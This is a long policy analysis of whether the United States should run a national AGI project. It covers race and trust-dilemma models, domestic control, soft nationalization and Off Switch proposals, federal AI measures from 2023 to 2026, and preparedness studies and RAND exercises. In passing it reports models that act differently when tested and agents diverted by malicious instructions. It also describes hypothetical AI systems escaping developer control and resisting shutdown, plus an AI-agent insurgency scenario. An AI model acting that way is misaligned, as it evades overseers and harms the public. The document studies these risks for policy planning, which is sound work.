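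A lead can be decisive only if it appears suddenly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger coming and could catch up or intervene. The advocates' argument therefore depends on a very rapid leap in ability, which would also give developers the least time to learn how to control the system. Losing control would do the most harm in that case, because the advocates assume that no army could stop such a system. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals will keep pace if their spies can get into the project and will have more reason to attack if their spies can't.

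The Manhattan Project's scientists considered a similar risk, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and calculations put the actual risk below that. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses expert surveys to justify assuming a 15% risk of catastrophe in a race, 50,000 times Compton's limit. The surveys record opinions, which vary widely, but few estimates are near three in a million.

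Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for six months and still finish first. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. His answer still works in principle, because a lead creates time for caution if those ahead choose to use it.

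Katzke and Futerman also concede that a rational state might race despite the danger. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad whether or not China keeps control. They will therefore choose to build it. The argument against racing depends on whether American restraint would make China hold back too.

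### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does:

Trust dilemma: both hold back > race alone > both race > hold back alone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, has a simple model of how one game turns into the other. Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a state, that losing to a rival costs it 10, and that a loss of control costs both sides 90. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control. The average payoffs for the United States are:

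Only the US builds: 10(1 − p) − 90p

Only China builds: −10(1 − p) − 90p

Both build: −90p

The table gives the American payoffs for two values of p. China's are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0 at either risk | −14 at 5% risk; −26 at 20% risk |
| US builds | 5 at 5% risk; −10 at 20% risk | −4.5 at 5% risk; −18 at 20% risk |

At a 5% risk, the United States does better to build in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries build and get −4.5, although both would prefer 0. At 20%, the United States still does better to build if China builds, but it does better to hold back if China holds back. The change comes at p = 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. (Katzke and Futerman's own table is a trust dilemma only if the first number in each pair belongs to the player named at the top. On the usual reading, holding back would always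 be best.)

In a trust dilemma, the remaining problem is how sure each side must be of the other. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is greater than

10(1 − p) / 90p

At a 50% risk of losing control, each government needs to be only 11% confident that the other will cooperate. At a 20% risk it needs to be 44% confident, and at a 12% risk, 81%. Katzke and Futerman argue that cooperation is possible even if inspections are far from perfect. That is true if both governments think the danger is very great. If they think it only slightly exceeds the threshold, they will need almost complete confidence in each other.

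Placing a higher value on winning could turn the trust dilemma back into a race. If winning were worth 30 and losing cost 30, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, and a 20% risk would no longer be enough to make holding back attractive. A greater fear of losing would instead raise the confidence in China that the United States needs. If defeat cost 50 and victory were still worth 10, the threshold would stay at 10%, but at a 20% risk the confidence needed would rise from 44% to 71%.

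The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Chinese leaders put it at 5%, they will build whether or not the United States does. American leaders who put it at 20% will then build too, because −18 is better than −26. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough.

The model also assumes that a state racing alone runs the same risk as two states racing each other. If a lone builder could instead take its time and reduce the risk to 5%, while a joint race carried a 20% risk, racing alone would be worth 5 and holding back alone −14. A joint race would still be worth −18 to each side. These payoffs make the game Chicken, which Kluth thinks fits AI best. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead is valuable here, though China has the same reason to want one.

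Roussel and colleagues add uncertainty and unequal rivals. Their threshold for joining a mutual pause can be written as

C > (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))·L − 1

Here C is how bad losing control would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, and r is the 15% risk that comes with racing. W runs from 0, where the winner gains no advantage, to 1, where it takes everything. σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and L is the chance that the rival finishes first if both behave the same way. When the rivals are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a state will join a pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Under a related formula, if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad, the state will pause even if its rival races.

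A large lead makes it safer for the leader to be careful, but it makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause. If the laggard's chance of winning an even contest is close to zero, it will join a pause only when C exceeds about 4.2, because cutting corners is its only hope of catching up. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to agree on, and with σ = 0.2, equal rivals need a C of only about 0.8. An American project that proved superintelligence was within reach could therefore make an agreement harder to get.

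The paper is a preprint, and two of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a state that "pauses" takes the greatest possible care and can still win. The results therefore apply more to slowing down than to an outright ban.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful. In their RAND model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When it doesn't, cooperation is more stable, but they may still accelerate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that risks that accumulate as AI develops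 could create conditions for cooperation.

Leaders' beliefs about the danger thus matter most in these models, but those beliefs have to come from outside the models. Analysts also disagree about what China wants. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. American officials can't ignore that plan, even though it isn't a state program. They would need intelligence analysts who could distinguish a company's plans from the government's, and AI experts whose estimates of the risk both governments might believe.

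### Who would control the project at home

A system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat opposition at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people commanding it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a successful coup far more likely. This objection is uncomfortable for advocates who want the United States to win so that democracy survives.

Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. These checks work partly because a ruler needs many people to cooperate, and he would need fewer if AI did the work of soldiers and administrators. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI itself would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions. Writing these principles and testing whether the system followed them would be difficult in a secret project trying to beat China.

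Merging the developers would remove another check. As long as several companies have similarly capable models, someone who misuses one doesn't have a monopoly. Congress can hire a competitor to examine a suspicious system, and a government agency can switch suppliers. With a single project, the only experts who fully understand its models would work for the people Congress is supposed to supervise.

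Defenders of a single project can answer that company executives are hardly accountable now, as Gibbons pointed out, and that one company might pull ahead of the rest anyway. One project is also easier to guard than several and, as Aschenbrenner argued, easier to delay. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to avoid catastrophe from AI, list centralized safeguards and the limited spread of dangerous models among the advantages of a single project. They rate four scenarios for each of four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

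| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies develop AI with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| States threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| States build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Compared with lightly regulated companies, the national project is rated better on misuse and worse on war and lock-in. The ratings are the judgments of two people who favor a halt, and someone less worried about losing control would weigh the risks differently. But the rating for loss of control is a useful challenge to the project's advocates, because a director who is hurrying to beat China may never want to stop the project, even if able to.

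One open question Barnett and Scher list is how a national project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because it continued after investigators discovered how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. To be able to stop its project, a government would have to decide beforehand which test results would halt training, and show the results to people outside the project who had the authority to enforce a halt.

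### What the alternatives would ask of the government

Convergence Analysis, Katzke's organization, has studied soft nationalization, which would let the government increase its control gradually without taking ownership. For example, a Pentagon contract could require a developer to guard its model weights, and a licensing law could require permission for very large training runs. Several companies would remain, so the government would keep the check that a merger removes. Unlike the outright nationalization that some people called for in 2026, this approach needs no new organization to run the laboratories, but it does need clear legal authority and enough technical staff to verify that companies comply. Without these, officials would depend on companies' reports or on private pressure that courts and voters couldn't see.

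Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and a contributor to the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, proposes an "Apollo" program for controllable AI. The government could fund systems that people can reliably correct and shut down, instead of rewarding the first team to reach AGI. The program's managers would need a test for controllability that a developer couldn't pass by training a model to behave well only during the test. Developing that test would itself take research, because Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. The program also wouldn't stop anyone else from building uncontrollable systems.

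The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a cheaper proposal, which is a congressional select committee on AGI. Senator McMahon chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. A new committee could question executives under oath and hear classified evidence, so Congress wouldn't have to approve money again without knowing how it would be spent. It would need security clearances and staff who understood AI well enough to challenge what companies and agencies told them. But it couldn't stop a dangerous training run, because committees investigate and propose laws but don't carry them out.

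Barnett and Scher recommend preparing an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if governments decide to. Officials would have to know where large stocks of chips are, be able to inspect them, and have plans for an emergency. The United States could do much of this alone. Hendrycks and colleagues, who consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic, also want governments to track chips, partly by adding a location feature to the chips' built-in software. People who disagree about a halt could therefore agree to build a chip registry and train inspectors.

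An international halt would also need rivals to trust the inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning secrets that make the inspected country less safe. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be an exception, because a project would need enormous data centers that are easy to spot. They also argue that nothing else in the economy would depend on the project's product until it succeeded. This fits a separate government project better than today's industry, in which companies sell access to each new model while they train the next. Katzke and Futerman admit that inspection would become harder if developers could train a model across many scattered sites or with far fewer chips.

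Some people want governments to build advanced AI together so that nobody has to race. This would revive the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. A 2020 survey they cite counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing might not be enough in the long run. The US government would also have to share valuable models with a rival, negotiate who could use them, and keep everyone else from copying them. Rendall and colleagues see better prospects for joint research on safety, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For that, the government would need scientists who are allowed to discuss some subjects with their Chinese counterparts and can judge what to keep secret.

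The remaining proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops. The country would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. It wouldn't try to win the race or restrict progress, so the strategy doesn't depend on winning or on Chinese cooperation. The country would mostly need to be able to withstand an attack or accident, which takes expensive, undramatic work such as keeping spare electrical transformers and practicing how to run a hospital without its network. This work would be useful under every other policy described here, including a national AGI project.

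## 2023 to 2025: the offices, orders and programs Washington created

A licensing system, a threat of sabotage and an Off Switch all require officials to know what AI companies are building. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the companies to report that information to the government. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, and for the rest of 2025 federal testers depended on agreements that any company could leave.

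### The 2023 order and its reporting duty

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs a law passed by Congress to impose duties on private companies. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government question companies about industries that matter to national defense. The order required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

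The report had to cover how the company protected the training run, who held the model weights, and what its red-team tests had found. In a red-team test, people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of large computing clusters also had to disclose where they were and how powerful they were. This second duty applied to clusters capable of 10^20 calculations per second. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in

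10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training is slower because chips never run at their theoretical maximum for long. The training threshold was almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, so the rule was meant for the next generation of models.

The order required companies to report their test results, but it did not require models to pass any test or give any official the power to delay a release. Its threshold was also a crude measure of danger because it relied on computing power, and a developer with a more efficient method could build a capable model below it. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

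### A testing institute without powers

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the order. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and does not regulate companies. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

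Through these tests, officials got their own evidence rather than relying only on the results that companies had to report. But a company could refuse to take part, and could release its model whatever the testers found.

In October 2024 Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 brought in agencies that could test for dangers the institute could not study in the open. The NSA was to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to examine whether they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. This division made sense because only someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can tell whether a model's instructions for building one are correct, and such people can't discuss the subject outside secure rooms. The institute remained the companies' main point of contact and was to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The Council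 on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also says the Biden system sent frontier testing through NIST.

The memorandum also directed agencies to warn developers about foreign spies and hackers, a measure that Harris and Harris recommended again in 2025. It did not bind the companies. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but the memorandum lasted until June 2026. According to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*, he then rescinded it, saying it had burdened federal use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three Democratic senators criticized that decision and called for investigations of reported military AI failures.

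### Revocation, a new name and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, ending companies' duty to report large training runs to the Commerce Department. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could restore the duty with another order. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The Department of War (2026) opened its AI strategy a year later with the order's policy sentence.

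In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress had never established the institute by law, so he could change its name and duties himself. CAISI kept the voluntary testing, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and Lutnick added the tasks of evaluating foreign AI and resisting foreign regulation of American products. The office's purpose changed, but it had no power over companies under either name. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The tests showed that CAISI could still evaluate models, but they reveal little about its access to unreleased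 American models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can test them.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 contained more than 90 recommendations, mostly about building data centers faster and spreading American AI. Several concerned readiness. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers, and the Department of Homeland Security was to set up a center where companies could share warnings about AI threats. The Pentagon was to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. The plan also promised large scientific datasets prepared for AI, which it called a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). None of this had legal force until an agency issued a rule, signed a contract or found the money.

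| Measure | Readiness ability | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | To know | Bound developers until January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | To know and to judge | None over companies |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | To know, to judge and, through warnings about spies, to withstand | Bound federal agencies until June 2026 |
| Revocation, January 2025 | None; it removed a way to know | Ended the reporting duty |
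| CAISI, June 2025 | To know and to judge | None over companies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mainly to know, to judge and to withstand | None by itself |

The government therefore put most of its effort into gathering information and assessing it. No measure named an official who could keep a dangerous model off the market. The Pentagon's emergency agreements would let the armed forces use more computers, but they would not let anyone shut down a developer's computers. Both Biden's and Trump's measures had this gap, but only Biden's required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs.

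### What Buchanan said the White House knew

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, discussed the government's preparations with Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025. He disliked the term AGI but expected extraordinarily capable AI systems, quite probably during Trump's term. So the Biden White House had taken forecasts that such systems would arrive soon seriously before leaving office.

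Buchanan also explained why the government found AI harder to follow than earlier inventions. The Pentagon had led or paid for early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, the internet and radar, so its officials learned how the technology worked and had a say in what happened to it. AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century to develop without the Pentagon leading or funding the early work. The Biden administration could restrict chip exports and ask companies for access to their models for testing, which Buchanan stressed was voluntary.

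Klein pressed Buchanan on why an administration that expected AGI within a few years had not planned more for it. Buchanan said his colleagues had thought about the effect on jobs, but he described questions that economists and officials still had to work out, and he had no program to hand to the next president. Klein was not persuaded that the government could leave so much of the response to later debate.

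Buchanan was defending his own record, so his praise for the export controls and the memorandum should be discounted somewhat. His concession about jobs is more reliable because it did not flatter him. By his account, the government in 2024 had officials who could assess the warning, which it had lacked in 1939, but they still had no plan for much of what they expected.

### The staff who left in 2025

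The Action Plan told agencies to recruit AI experts in the same year that the government lost much of its technical staff. On his first day in office, Trump turned the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists who repaired federal websites and databases, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to shrink the government. The Associated Press reported in February that about 40 of the original staff had lost their jobs and 21 more, roughly a third of those who remained, had resigned together. On March 1 the government closed 18F, a software team of about 90 people that worked for other agencies. NIST, the parent agency of the AI Safety Institute, dismissed 73 recently hired or promoted employees in March. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February.

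The largest of these losses was at CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 people had left, nearly a third of the workforce. Many took offers of paid leave or early retirement, so the government didn't necessarily lose the people it could best spare.

These figures don't measure the loss of AI expertise. Most people at 18F and the Digital Service built software and would never have tested a frontier model, but they could have told an agency whether a contractor's AI system worked. CISA's losses affect readiness more directly, because its staff help the country withstand cyberattacks, whether by a person or an AI agent.

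The Pentagon's AI oversight was also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only three of the oversight office's ten authorized positions were filled as of February 2026. The office had been in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, and the department was trying to adopt AI faster while those jobs were vacant.

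### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), published the same day, named the Apollo program as the inspiration instead. The order describes a shared computing system for scientists, which is more ordinary than either project.

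The system, called the American Science and Security Platform, combines the Energy Department's supercomputers with federal datasets and commercial cloud services. The department is to train foundation models (general models adaptable to many tasks) for particular sciences. AI agents then use these models to suggest a hypothesis, simulate it and plan an experiment, which a robotic laboratory may carry out. The results go back into the data, and the agents try again. A team looking for a new alloy, for example, could have the agents simulate thousands of mixtures and make only the most promising few.

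Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, considered a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 and concluded that the comparison quickly fails. *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* gives private ownership as the main reason, but also argues that the Energy Department inherited useful habits from the bomb project. Private contractors run its 17 national laboratories under federal supervision, as companies ran Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the department has almost 80 years' experience of guarding nuclear secrets. The laboratories can also work with competing companies while keeping each one's secrets from the others, as the Idaho laboratory does with nuclear reactor designers.

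The two efforts compare as follows.

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One product, an atomic bomb | Faster research in at least 20 areas, from fusion to computer chips |
| Money | About $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | More than $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, pledged by November 2026 |
| Ownership | The government owned the plants and the product | The government runs the platform; companies own the frontier models on it |
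| Secrecy | Nearly total, even toward Congress | Public awards, with some classified work on nuclear weapons |
| Deadline | Before Germany, then as soon as possible | A first demonstration within 270 days; main goal within a decade |

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* gives the financial figures for Genesis, which make the program look larger than it is. Industry's share consists of computing time, model access and similar contributions, and the agencies' total doesn't separate new money from existing research budgets. Even if everyone spent the whole $7.5 billion in one year, it would be about 0.025% of GDP, one-sixteenth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, and about 1% of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta first planned for 2026.

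Congressional leaders gave Groves unlimited money without knowing what he was building, whereas Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary for science who directs Genesis, has to persuade Congress to fund it every year. The order makes nearly every large step depend on money from Congress. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. The Senate's draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November 2026, the department was still running on the previous year's budget under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding".

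Some scientists fear that the Genesis Mission is taking money from other research. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it when he spoke to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Congress has given the mission little money, which makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it.

The Genesis Mission keeps only some of its work secret. Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, is to work on classified AI. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports that users of the platform must pass vetting and that the department has its own teams attack the system with AI to find weaknesses. But the mission depends on hundreds of universities and companies joining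 it, which would be impossible if they knew as little about its work as the Oak Ridge workers knew about the Manhattan Project.

### What Genesis had delivered by late 2026

The order required only that the department "seek to demonstrate" by August 21, 2026 that the platform could work on at least one scientific challenge. The department presented it on July 22, a month early but after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a pre-recorded video that disappointed some of the audience. The video showed researchers signing on once and choosing among commercial models without buying each one separately. This removes an obstacle for scientists at different laboratories, who had struggled to share tools, but a recording is weak evidence that the platform works.

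The department also announced 278 awards that day to teams from 342 institutions. It had allocated $250 million of a planned $293 million, including $60 million over three years for a nuclear energy project. Most of the other awards were small first-phase grants. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). By November a consortium of outside partners had grown to about 70 organizations and laboratory teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, but upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished.

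The program's first year produced infrastructure and grants. That pace is slower than the Manhattan Project's, but it is reasonable for a program that aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years, a goal added after the order.

Genesis is not a national AGI project. The order never mentions AGI, and the government neither directs nor owns the companies most likely to build it. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD are partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), and they decide what to train next. The best counterargument is that Gil wants AI to carry out the whole scientific method, from reading earlier research to analyzing results, and a system that could do this in every science would come close to AGI. But if one of the partners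 built that system, the Energy Department would be using it as a customer.

The mission may still improve readiness. Scientists who use frontier models every day learn where those models fail, and the laboratories already employ people who can judge whether a model's advice about nuclear materials is dangerous. But the order does not require the department to share such findings with CAISI or authorize it to act on them.

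### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress assigned planning for AGI to the Pentagon. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The proposal became law on December 18 as part of the annual defense authorization act. By then the committee had been renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but its instructions still included AGI.

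The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach AGI. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against its use. It must also determine how commanders can override AI and how much money, staff and equipment the department will need. This is the closest thing in federal law to an order to prepare for AGI, but the section doesn't define AGI, so the members must first agree on what the term means.

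The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. Its members can change budgets and plans, but they have little time, and the law gives the committee no staff or money of its own. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) warns that the members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and postpone the difficult disagreements.

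The law required the Pentagon to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and its unclassified part must be public. The committee must meet at least once every three months, which could mean only three or four meetings before the report, and it ends on December 31, 2027. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days. By June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found nothing public to show that the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the Pentagon may have established it on time without saying so.

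Other sections of the act cover AI that the armed forces already use or may soon buy, and they will take effect slowly. A separate Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing models and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department, so the team might not have to assess a very powerful model that only a few specialists use. The act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Harris and Harris had asked for much closer help, and developers would still decide how much of the guidance to follow.

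## 2024 to early 2026: studies and exercises that tested federal readiness

While the government was setting up these offices, outside researchers wrote scenarios, ran role-playing exercises and brought experts together at the Capitol to work out how officials would cope with an AI emergency. This work shows which questions officials would struggle to answer, but it reveals much less about how well the government would perform, because the government had not yet faced a real AI emergency.

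### The 2024 preparedness study

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the federal government could detect an AI emergency and respond in time. They published the study in July 2024, while Biden's reporting duty was still in force. They wrote three scenarios rather than running an exercise, asked how officials would find out about each threat and what they could then do, and listed the gaps.

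In the first scenario, a company lets its newest model do AI research, which speeds up the work tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the executives refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Soon hardly anyone at the company understands the experiments, and the model escapes human control. The company's previous model had made research two to three times as fast, which is close to METR's later estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic.

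In the second scenario, a developer pauses work on a dangerous model until it has better safeguards, and a foreign state steals the weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the refusals. In either case, the government has few options once the weights are out. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus on prevention for these scenarios, through secure data centers and limits on which weights a company may publish.

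They then follow a warning through the government and find three places where it could fail:

- Detection. Biden's order made companies report the results of safety tests. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone.
- Escalation. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.
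- Response. Officials had only begun to consider many of these situations, and the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI.

The study makes ten recommendations. Officials would regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, staff a hotline with people who can recognize an AI emergency, and station inspectors inside companies, as the government does at nuclear power plants. A new office, modeled on the White House office for pandemics, would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president. Agencies would decide in advance who does what, write plans with "triggers" that put them into effect, and hold drills. The other recommendations are to train officials, protect model weights and work with other countries.

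Some of this reasoning is circular. Wasil and colleagues wrote the first scenario so that worried employees don't know which official to contact, then recommended a hotline to fix that. The gap in the reporting duty is better evidence, since anyone can check it against the order, and it became much wider when Trump revoked the order six months later. Anthropic's offer to give METR "employee-like" access resembles the proposal for resident inspectors, except that METR isn't part of the government.

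The study is also incomplete on the hardest step it recommends, which is for the government to halt the dangerous model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours. It leaves open, for future research, what information and powers officials would need to do this. After that, according to the study, the United States would probably nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with China.

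### RAND's five problems

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, has described more broadly what a government should prepare for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on March 25, 2025. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could replace a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. He described five problems that AGI might cause:

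- Wonder weapons. One state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not answer with one of its own.
- Shifts in power. AGI might change what makes armed forces strong, for example by favoring large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that search. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it.
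- Nonexperts with dangerous weapons. A model could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step of making a weapon. Knowing the steps is not the same as carrying them out, but other advances are making that easier too.
- AI that acts on its own. A system with advanced programming skills might break out of its developer's computers, pursue aims nobody gave it and resist being turned off.
- Instability. The race for AGI might itself lead to war. Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken belief could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

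The list gives no probabilities, so an official can't use it to decide where to spend money first. Preparing for one problem can make another worse. A government that fears a foreign wonder weapon has a reason to hurry, and hurrying adds to instability. Keeping weapons knowledge from nonexperts may require limits on access to models, but a country that wants to gain from a shift in power needs its soldiers and companies to use those models widely.

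In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre said the government should understand the technology, let military and intelligence staff experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Senator Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee, introduced his bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI four months later.

### What players could not decide in RAND's exercises

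RAND has also run "Day After" exercises, which use a method that researchers had earlier applied to the spread of nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Ten to 16 people play the president's most senior security officials for two hours, without preparation. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players want to know and what they wish they had.

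Girven, one of the RAND researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to 13 or 14 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these exercises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account. It covers four runs of the exercise, which began in the spring of 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack on their own, have spread around the world and are seizing factories.

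| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
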